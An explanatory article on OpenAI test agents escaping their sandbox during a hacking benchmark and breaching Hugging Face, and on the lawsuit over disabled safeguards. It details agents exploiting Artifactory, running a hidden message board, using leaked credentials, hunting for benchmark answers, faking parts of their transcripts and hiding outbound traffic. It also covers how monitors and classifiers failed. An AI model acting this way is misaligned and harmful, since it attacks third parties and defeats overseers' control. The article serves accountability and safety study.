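# The allegation that OpenAI deliberately weakened its agents' safeguards before the Hugging Face hack

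## The Hugging Face hack and the lawsuit over it

In July 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the intrusion in San Francisco Superior Court. Part of LASST's case concerns OpenAI's decision before the test to run those systems with safeguards against hacking switched off.

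OpenAI develops ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models. Hugging Face, a New York-based start-up according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), runs a platform where AI developers store and share models and datasets. OpenAI was one of its customers.

LASST is much smaller and newer than either company. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years of experience, founded it in 2024, according to AIWI's *LASST*, a guide for people thinking of reporting safety problems at AI companies. LASST also runs a legal defence fund for such people. In its fundraising profile, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, the group says it focuses mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. Whitmer had already co-written open letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware as part of a campaign to hold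 OpenAI to its charitable mission, according to a speaker introduction from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

### The test

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can pursue a task over many steps. It issues a command, receives the result, and uses that result to choose the next command. The agents in OpenAI's tests had a programmer's usual tools, including a command line and a way to install software packages. Many ran at the same time, each on its own task.

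The tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, which developers use to measure a model and compare it with others. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in everyday programs, in the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript, and in the core of the Linux operating system. An agent has to turn a vulnerability into a working attack, and an automatic check tests whether it has succeeded. An agent that gets hold of worked solutions beforehand can score well without having the skill.

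OpenAI runs evaluations of this kind before it releases a model, to find out what the model can do and what protections it will need. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI explained that it ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and the company's other systems, "with certain safeguards disabled" so that the results would show the models' real abilities. It left off its production classifiers, the separate filters that detect and block high-risk cyber activity on its released models. The models also had "reduced cyber refusals", as OpenAI (2026) put it in its 21 July disclosure of the incident, so they were less likely than the public versions to refuse a hacking request.

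That left the sandbox's isolation as the main barrier between the agents and everyone else's computers. OpenAI had deliberately left one opening in it so that agents could install the software packages they needed. They did this through an internal copy of Artifactory, a third-party program that fetched packages from the internet for the agents and stored them.

### The intrusion

Two models took part in the hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers with its safeguards on. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work in groups.

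The agents left notes for one another in Artifactory's storage, and the notes grew into a shared message board that OpenAI had neither intended nor authorised. Starting on 8 July, agents also exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

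Once online, the agents looked for answers to the test. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to ExploitGym, including solutions. Fortune (2026) likewise reported in late July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the benchmark. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's review of the incident, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Neither company has reported that anyone at OpenAI instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

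Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of the infrastructure behind Hugging Face's live service by combining flaws in its systems with users' login credentials that they found already exposed on the internet. By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They went from access to one server process to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also altered one private code repository and proposed that the change be adopted, but Hugging Face never merged or released it.

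The incident also affected four other services. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI wrote that its models had used exposed credentials to enter one account on each. The models relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two.

The number of agents involved comes from later work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, which OpenAI asked to study the agents' behaviour. They published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, and OpenAI had limited their assignment to events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. In its complaint, LASST says that about 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Ordonez and Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI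 sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, trace the figure of 700 to METR and Redwood Research. These figures count running copies of models, not separate systems, and some copies did far more than others.

Hugging Face detected the intruder first and stopped the activity on its systems. On 16 July it announced that it had suffered an attack, which it suspected was the work of an AI agent acting on its own, though it did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, six days after the last activity at Hugging Face that OpenAI has described, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual behaviour in its own research environment. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July the two companies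 established that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

### The lawsuit

LASST filed its complaint ten weeks later, representing itself alongside the law firm Gerstein Harrow. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which quotes the complaint at length, identifies the defendants as OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees it. Hugging Face is not a party. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in July, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to a programme that supplies OpenAI's models to cyber defenders.

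A complaint opens a civil lawsuit by setting out what the plaintiff believes the defendant did and which laws the defendant broke. The defendant can then contest the facts, or argue that they would not violate the law even if they were true. No court has found LASST's allegations true. Some are harder to dispute than others, because LASST drew much of its narrative from OpenAI's technical report and from the METR and Redwood Research analysis. OpenAI has therefore already published a good part of what LASST alleges about the agents' conduct, but that does not settle what its staff knew at the time or whether the company broke the law.

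LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which allows suits over unlawful or unfair business practices. It alleges that OpenAI violated the state's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). According to LASST, OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused others to access them, took or used data from them, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code. To hold OpenAI liable for its agents' actions, LASST cites AB 316, a recent California law that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST bases its own right to sue on the staff time it diverted to briefing regulators and the public about the hack.

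Separately, LASST argues that OpenAI acted unfairly by leaving other people to bear the consequences of what it calls the company's "unsafe decision-making". Both this argument and the remedies LASST seeks are aimed at how OpenAI develops and tests its models. LASST asks for attorneys' fees and injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it), but not damages. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer system without authorisation, whether directly or through agents that it develops or uses. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that others would bar the company from unlawful or unfair business practices, including unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. Whitmer told Lotz that he hoped an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change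 their development processes.

An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, which helps explain why LASST's complaint also lists incidents that came to light after July. These include intrusions into Australian government websites and an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. LASST argues from these incidents that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again unless the court intervenes.

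According to a CNBC report cited by Constantin, the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its own rogue systems. In mid-November, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reported another lawsuit over the hack, and *Californien sagsøger OpenAI* (Cedar News, 2026) identifies the state itself as the plaintiff.

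### The allegation about safeguards

Press accounts of the complaint word the safeguards allegation differently, and the differences affect how much LASST has to prove. Lotz gives the broadest version. In her summary, LASST argues that OpenAI violated the anti-hacking law as a result of its "decision to disable cyber guardrails" for its agents and to deploy them on tasks they could not solve as intended, among other practices. The quoted words are hers, and she describes both the disabling and the deployment as choices. The two are presumably connected because an agent with no legitimate route to an answer is more likely to try an illegitimate one, and an agent without guardrails has less to stop it.

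Constantin's version is narrower and covers only LASST's claim that OpenAI left its classifiers off for its hacking tests. Bot Mutiny quotes the passage of the complaint in which LASST states that OpenAI ran the evaluations "without the production classifiers intended to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity". That wording matches a sentence in OpenAI's technical report almost exactly, so on this point LASST is repeating what OpenAI had already made public.

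The suit also alleges that OpenAI failed to rein in agents that it knew were "running amok without proper safeguards", according to the summary that opens Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. In the complaint, which Lotz quotes, LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access to Hugging Face "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness here means that they deliberately avoided confirming something they believed was probably true. OpenAI has not admitted to knowledge or willful blindness.

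None of these accounts quotes LASST as writing that OpenAI "intentionally weakened" its safeguards. OpenAI did use the word "intentionally" in its own disclosure of 21 July. The company wrote that a set of protections it had described that week for models that work on long tasks were "intentionally not enabled" in the evaluation, because the purpose was to test cyber capabilities. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) used milder language, describing the models as "operating under reduced safeguards".

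OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Ordonez and Zahn that the hack was "a serious incident" and that the company had acted in response, but that the lawsuit was "completely without merit". He did not deny that the safeguards were off, and a denial would have been hard to reconcile with the company's earlier publications. OpenAI presents the decision to run the test with the safeguards off as a normal part of measuring what a model can do at its most capable, while LASST treats it as one of the steps by which the company broke the law.

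## What weakening the safeguards means

The word "safeguards" covers several things. OpenAI reduced refusals and left the classifiers off, but it kept the sandbox on. It also had security monitoring, but the closest form, which reads a model's reasoning as it works, did not yet cover tests of this kind. LASST also objects to the tasks, because some may have had no solution.

### Refusals and standing instructions

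Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining dangerous requests until it usually declines them. The model produces refusals the same way it produces any other text, with no outside mechanism enforcing them, so different training or a cleverly worded request can make them rarer. In an agent, this training can affect every step of a task. For example, an agent that has accepted a hacking exercise may still stop when its next command would reach a stranger's server.

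The passage that Bot Mutiny quotes from the complaint about missing safeguards concerns only the classifiers, but OpenAI also reduced refusals. In July, OpenAI wrote that it had done so "for evaluation purposes" in all the models involved, but it didn't explain how. A possible explanation is in its technical report, where OpenAI wrote that research workloads often lack the safety training that goes into the versions it offers to customers. The research prototype may therefore never have had all of that training, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had a public version that refused more often.

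Normal refusals might not have been enough to stop the attack, because some agents recognised that they were straying from their task and carried on. In reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent noted that "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", added that this was arguably unauthorised, and went back to looking for a solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, gives several examples of similar reasoning among agents that joined the attack. Those agents could tell that the attack was out of bounds but lacked a disposition to stop. Training a model to refuse a user's harmful request does not necessarily teach it to give up a harmful shortcut of its own.

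Agents also work under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every task. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The agents in the test had a lighter, more generic one. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments to measure how often its models broke into infrastructure outside their assigned ExploitGym task. It found that the Codex system prompt, together with the Codex software that connects a model to its tools, could cut that rate to less than 1% of its level under the lighter setup.

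OpenAI has an interest in a result that makes its commercial products look safer than its research setup. Even at face value, the result does not rule out the hack. About 700 agents joined the attack, and 1% of 700 is seven, which could be enough to pass a working exploit to many others on a shared message board. Still, of all the protections missing from the test, the instruction to leave other people's systems alone seems like the one that would have interfered least, because it does not stop an agent from attacking the program in its assigned task.

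### The classifiers, and why developers leave them off

A classifier is a safeguard that runs separately from the main model, so it still works when the main model would answer a prohibited request. OpenAI has released two classifiers for other companies to use, which Fortune (2025) described as AI models that assess whether a user's prompt and the larger model's answer meet a set of rules.

OpenAI chose to leave its production classifiers off so that it could measure the model's own ability. Suppose a model can solve 60 out of 100 hacking tasks, but a filter blocks it on 55 of those. With the filter on, the model scores five, which reflects the filter as much as the model. Anyone who stole the model, or found wording that got past the filter, could use it to solve all 60. A developer that relied on the lower score would underestimate the danger and might release the model with weaker protections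 than it needs. The developer can also test the model with the filter on to measure how well the protections work.

OpenAI tests both its internal and its public models this way, and it is not the only company to do so. Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic was to assume that outsiders might steal a model or trick it into misbehaving, and so to test versions without safety mechanisms that could hide dangerous abilities. *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations.

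Common practice is some evidence that OpenAI's setting was routine, but weaker evidence that it was safe, since two leading developers disclosed within weeks of each other that their hacking tests had reached other people's systems. The need to measure an agent's hacking ability is a reason to leave it free to hack the program it is being tested on, but not to leave it free to hack anything else.

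### The sandbox

OpenAI left the sandbox on. Each agent worked in its own container, a sealed-off computing environment, and OpenAI controlled the container's network connections separately. Some tasks were supposed to run without any internet access, while others could fetch web pages through a controlled service called WebCache. Agents got software packages through Artifactory.

Some of these barriers worked for a time. On 9 July, an agent running on the research prototype gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. A second agent did the same that night and tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out by exploiting Artifactory.

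Artifactory was also a poor barrier because, as Wijk and colleagues explain, it does not isolate the activity of different users, so agents could see traces of other agents installing packages even before they began to communicate deliberately. OpenAI had also given many research workloads the same Artifactory login, and in May agents used it to set up their first message board without exploiting any flaw.

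OpenAI had tightened these controls shortly before the hack. After agents' activity brought Artifactory down in early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the routes it knew were vulnerable, and restricted the requests that agents could make. Containment was stricter when the cyber tests resumed on 7 July than it had been a week earlier, but still not strict enough to stop the agents from finding other flaws within days. OpenAI had by then seen them take over Artifactory once.

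### Monitoring

OpenAI had two kinds of monitoring, but only one covered the test. A security tool monitored the research environment for signs of intrusion, such as unusual network activity or odd use of logins. It raised alarms before the hack, but only those on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents.

The other kind reads a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes for itself before it acts. OpenAI already used this on its internal coding agents, but says it had historically focused on those agents rather than on research workloads. The company estimates that the system it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible, since agents wrote openly about attacking a third party, but it benefits from hindsight because OpenAI had by then tuned its monitoring to the kinds of behaviour seen in the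 incident.

It is less clear whether OpenAI chose to do without closer monitoring. The protections for long tasks that it intentionally left off may have included a form of it. Agentpedia (2026), a secondary source, lists "trajectory monitoring", roughly a check on an agent's whole course of action, among the measures in OpenAI's July post on those protections. If that is right, and the measure was ready in time, OpenAI had closer monitoring available and decided against using it. Its August account reads more as if OpenAI had not yet extended monitoring to research work.

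This kind of monitoring depends on an accurate record of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. All the fakery they saw was small-scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that reach its monitors and automatic graders. If so, tampering would not have prevented a monitor from seeing what the agents did in July, though OpenAI could not safely assume the same of a more capable model.

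LASST's complaint appears to focus on how OpenAI responded to warnings, not on whether it switched monitoring off. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Lotz reports an allegation that it did. LASST alleges that OpenAI took the compromised copy of Artifactory offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, and that agents then quickly built a new message board. Drawing on the METR and Redwood Research analysis, it adds that the agents did not try to notify humans, so OpenAI would have had to notice the problem itself.

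### Tasks with no known solution

LASST also objects that OpenAI set its agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way, as Lotz reported. The published evidence largely supports this. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may only be very hard. Others are probably impossible, because some vulnerabilities do not allow a working attack, and it can be difficult to tell in advance which ones do. Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible when no attack can succeed through the specified vulnerability. They say that the benchmark's developers included such tasks unintentionally, and they found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

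Those agents misunderstood the scoring, which made matters worse. To pass a task, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of a break-in. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. In OpenAI's version of the test, that would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the public paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, so they kept looking for a way to fool a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

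Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's July account had emphasized the goal of stealing solutions. The agents gained nothing on either account, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that the attack had not improved their scores.

OpenAI chose how hard its agents would try, though as far as the published evidence shows, it did not set out to give them impossible tasks. To measure the models' full ability, it let some of them reason far more than the versions its customers use, and the agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. It had also trained the prototype to persist. In its August post, OpenAI listed "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the hack, meaning that agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared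 impossible.

Removing every unsolved task would have damaged the test, because a task that defeated all earlier models is where a stronger model would reveal a new skill. A better remedy would be to let agents report that a task looks impossible and reward them when they are right. LASST's point about the tasks is stronger as a criticism of the whole setup than of any single choice, because hard or broken tasks are a common nuisance in testing but become dangerous when agents are skilled at hacking and have little reason to stop.

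### Whether the classifiers would have stopped the hack

OpenAI has argued that its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is true of the classifiers, which OpenAI wrote would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in ExploitGym. But ExploitGym's tasks require working attacks, so a classifier that blocks high-risk hacking would have prevented the hack by stopping the test as soon as the agents began their assigned work. OpenAI's point therefore does not help either side much.

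Setting the classifiers to raise alarms without blocking anything would not have solved the problem either. Tens of thousands of agents were all writing attack code on instruction, so nearly every alarm would have concerned legitimate work. OpenAI needed a way to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anyone else.

The distinction is easy to draw in principle. Each agent's target ran in a separate container, and nothing outside that container was a legitimate target. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Hugging Face Breach*, a law firm's blog post, says that OpenAI was measuring general hacking ability in isolation, not testing whether its models could breach a third party. Blocking attacks on outside targets would not have interfered with what the test was meant to measure.

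A filter that judges only the content of a request would still be unreliable, because attack code looks much the same whoever it is aimed at. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that this problem also affected Hugging Face's security team. When the team asked Anthropic's Claude models to help analyse the intrusion logs, Anthropic's guardrails blocked the requests because they could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. The team had to use an open-weight Chinese model on its own hardware instead.

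The agents also hid where their requests were going, whether or not they meant to. In one case they put a small web page containing code into a very long web address and had an outside screenshot service open it. The service ran the code, which fetched data from elsewhere, and the agents read the results from the screenshot. A filter that only checked for forbidden addresses could easily have missed this, while a reviewer that followed the agent's reasoning and recent actions would have had a better chance of catching it.

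OpenAI already offered its customers a reviewer of roughly that kind. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, a second model examines any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks it. OpenAI later ran this system on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. OpenAI did not say how many legitimate steps the reviewer would also have flagged, and in a hacking test there could be many. Someone would have had to adapt the reviewer by telling it which targets were allowed.

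OpenAI had a good reason to leave the production classifiers off, since they were the wrong tool for the test, so their absence is not LASST's best point. OpenAI had less reason to run the test without stricter instructions, a reviewer adapted to the assigned targets, or a monitor on the agents' reasoning. Each of these could plausibly have reduced the risk to outsiders while still letting the agents hack what they were supposed to hack.

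### Whether "weakened" is the right word

The word "weakened" implies a comparison with stronger safeguards. Customers used GPT-5.6 Sol behind classifiers, while OpenAI tested it without them and, in its own words, "with reduced safeguards". It is therefore fair to say that OpenAI removed protections the model normally had.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI weakened the safeguards on the prototype, which only a small number of staff used. OpenAI built its production classifiers for customers' requests and may never have connected them to the prototype. If so, running it without them could have been an omission or the normal setting for research. "Weakened" therefore describes GPT-5.6 Sol better than the prototype, which did most of the damage. Some of OpenAI's critics avoid this problem by alleging that safeguards were absent rather than removed. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney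 General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), for example, accuses OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

LASST can reply that leaving a safeguard off by default is still a choice if the people in charge know it is off. OpenAI knew that the classifiers were off and gave a reason. By its own account, it also reduced refusals in every model involved, including the prototype. It then asked these models to attack software, allowed some of them far more reasoning than any customer gets, and relied mainly on isolation to protect everyone else. On 7 July it resumed the tests under those conditions, although agents had recently taken control of the service that was the main opening in the sandbox. On this reading, it hardly matters whether anyone turned a safeguard off, because OpenAI decided to go ahead without it.

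OpenAI's best answer is that classifiers and isolation do different jobs. Classifiers protect the public from customers who misuse a model. In a hacking test, the developer wants the model to hack, so it protects the public by isolating the model from other people's computers. OpenAI did not relax this isolation for the test and had just strengthened it. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

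That answer is convincing about the classifiers, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI relied on a single line of defence. The company was testing how well its models could break into software, and the sandbox was itself software, so the better the models were, the less OpenAI could rely on the sandbox. OpenAI accepted part of this criticism in July, when it wrote that the incident pointed to a need for stronger "cyber protections during evaluation time" and better monitoring of internal tests.

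### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI first stopped the test by blocking ExploitGym from running on its systems on 20 July, and it later removed Artifactory from the research environment. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the prototype. It said it would bring models back case by case, with restrictions on their network access and instructions, as well as monitoring and review.

In its August report, OpenAI still described its cyber tests as running without blocking classifiers. Its longer-term plan is to make the test environment safer instead. High-risk code now has to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls, so that if one layer fails, the other should still contain it. OpenAI has barred these workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a store of cached pages that some tasks need.

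OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The agents took nearly 13 hours to extend their access across Hugging Face's clusters, so a response on that schedule could have interrupted them early.

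OpenAI also plans to train its models more heavily not to gain unauthorised access or otherwise harm third parties, and to discourage them from exploiting weaknesses in their tests. It will check the behaviour of models it uses only internally, which would include any successor to the prototype. When it published the plan, OpenAI was still working on a system to shut down an evaluation automatically if the staff on call did not respond.

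## The evidence the complaint cites

When LASST sued, it could not yet demand OpenAI's internal documents, so it had to rely on published material. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint cites the two reports of 26 August, an OpenAI blog post and later disclosures about other incidents. These sources contain much less about OpenAI's staff than about its agents. The lack of information about staff matters most for the decision to restart the hacking tests on 7 July.

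### OpenAI's technical report

OpenAI wrote the technical report about its own conduct. Its staff could search the company's logs and the agents' recorded reasoning, and they compared findings with Hugging Face. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check the key findings. LASST relies on the report for the allegation that the tests ran without production classifiers, for most of the dates in the complaint, and for the speed of the attack inside Hugging Face.

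OpenAI has an interest in how its own failure is described, so its admissions deserve more weight than its explanations. It admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But it limited the report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to misbehaving models. It did not name any decision-makers or explain why it let a test continue after an alarm on 27 June and restarted the tests on 7 July, two decisions that matter a great deal to LASST's case.

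OpenAI also reconstructed much of the story afterwards by reviewing millions of records of its models' work. Some of the events it found may have gone unnoticed at the time. A date in its chronology therefore shows when an agent did something, but is evidence of what staff knew only where OpenAI says that someone saw it.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, joined them under contract. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

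OpenAI gave the investigators generous access but controlled it. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research prototype, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text. It let them quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other AI companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stood by their findings.

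Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warned that these agents made mistakes and often sided with the agent they were reading about. This affects the two numbers LASST repeats. The count of about 1,200 agents on the message board matches a simple text search for agents that had used it. The count of about 700 attackers presumably depended more on the AI analysts' judgement of what each agent was doing, so it is probably less exact.

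The investigators said they covered 26 June to 13 July, a longer period than the one given in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The difference is small in practice, because they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. They had also agreed with OpenAI to leave out how effective the safeguards were and how well OpenAI responded. LASST can therefore use their work to show how many agents took part, what the agents understood and whether they told anyone, but not what OpenAI's staff knew in May or June.

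The investigators wrote that the classifiers were "intentionally off". They thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they had not tested this. They estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers also hindered their own investigation until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without classifiers.

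One finding in OpenAI's favor is that the test instructions told agents to use only the vulnerability specified in their task and warned that they would fail if they used another method. OpenAI therefore did not ask for anything like the attack on Hugging Face. But the instruction was about how to pass the test and was no substitute for a rule against touching other people's systems.

### From May to the end of June

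The agents' misuse of Artifactory began with ordinary training tasks, before the hacking tests in July. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and others began to do the same. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory, as LASST alleges.

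OpenAI writes that around the same time "an internal team observed" instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. It does not identify the team or say whether the team warned anyone else. The team's observation is the earliest evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew agents were both communicating in secret and getting online.

Two other episodes in May involved Hugging Face. On 13 May, an agent with permitted web access found a Hugging Face login token exposed on the internet and used it to look for a file. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, where they also set up a small program to relay web traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July intrusion. It does not report that any employee noticed either episode at the time. Noticing either one would have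 given an employee a specific reason to worry about Hugging Face.

On 26 June, the date given in the complaint, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of Artifactory by exploiting a flaw in how it renewed login tokens. They created administrator accounts for themselves and later installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service. Wijk and colleagues saw only one early transcript, which came from the agent that OpenAI believes gained administrator access first. That agent also came across other agents' messages in Artifactory.

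The next day, an OpenAI security tool detected a scan of the internal network for open connections and raised an alarm. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test that was using Artifactory as "an improvised message board and a network pivot" (a pivot is a stepping stone to other systems). The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

This entry in OpenAI's chronology is among the most useful to LASST because it shows that staff had connected the suspicious activity to the hacking test, to Artifactory and to communication between agents eleven days before agents used the rebuilt Artifactory to reach the internet. But OpenAI does not suggest that the responders knew about the administrator takeover on 27 June. From its wording, they appear to have discovered it only on 5 July, after agents had had the access for more than a week.

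### The restart on 7 July

Heavy use by agents crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas and the add-ons that could run commands. Concluding that someone had gained administrator control, they took the service offline and cancelled the agents' logins. The complaint is right about the date, though the service had already crashed before responders took it offline.

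OpenAI brought a rebuilt copy online early on 6 July and reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. According to OpenAI, the rebuild wiped the old message board. That day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed, which suggests at least some of the new blocks worked. OpenAI did not say who made the attempts.

The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments", so the company decided to restart them. Researchers then launched tests with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days.

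Whether the choice was informed depends on what the person who approved it had been told. By then, people at OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of the main opening in the sandbox. Responders had linked earlier suspicious activity to ExploitGym, and an internal team had seen agents reach the internet in May. Someone who knew all three facts would have known that this test could lead agents to attack the barriers around them, and that agents had succeeded at least once.

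OpenAI says that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", which allows for a different explanation. That statement is hard to reconcile with the finding of 27 June unless the on-call staff failed to pass the finding on, or did so without making its importance clear. Either is plausible in a large company. If the leaders treated what happened on 5 July as a software flaw that they had found and fixed, restarting two days later would have seemed less reckless to them than it does now.

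OpenAI also had reason to think its tighter controls on Artifactory had made the environment safer, but those controls depended on Artifactory withstanding the same kind of agent that had just broken it.

The published evidence supports calling the restart an informed choice in one respect, since OpenAI knew its containment had failed and chose to continue after repairing it. It does not show that anyone knew the rebuilt service had another flaw or that agents would attack Hugging Face. It also does not show that the person who gave approval knew what the internal team had seen in May.

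### After the restart

The new arrangements soon failed. The earliest agents in the investigators' transcripts started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's chronology, an agent reached a public bug-tracking website through Artifactory about three hours later, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

Agents set up a new message channel later the same day, 8 July. OpenAI dates the first message to about 16:00. Wijk and colleagues describe one channel that was active by 17:00 and another that opened at about 23:00 and became the main one. They also describe an agent making test entries about seven hours before it opened the main channel, so OpenAI may have counted a test entry as the first message. Either way, LASST's claim that agents quickly built a new board is accurate.

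On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them for the other agents. Agents used such credentials to request access to private datasets, and a few got it. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return confidential files, including credentials for the live service. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on those servers. The complaint's account of these two days closely matches both reports. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publishing theirs, so the agreement between the two reports is some evidence that they are accurate, though the investigators took some technical details from timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

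OpenAI reports no warning that led its staff to this activity before the 19 July alert. This weakens any claim that OpenAI watched the attack on Hugging Face and let it continue. Law360's summary, which says OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok", could be read as making that claim, but the evidence for the phrase comes from the weeks before the attack.

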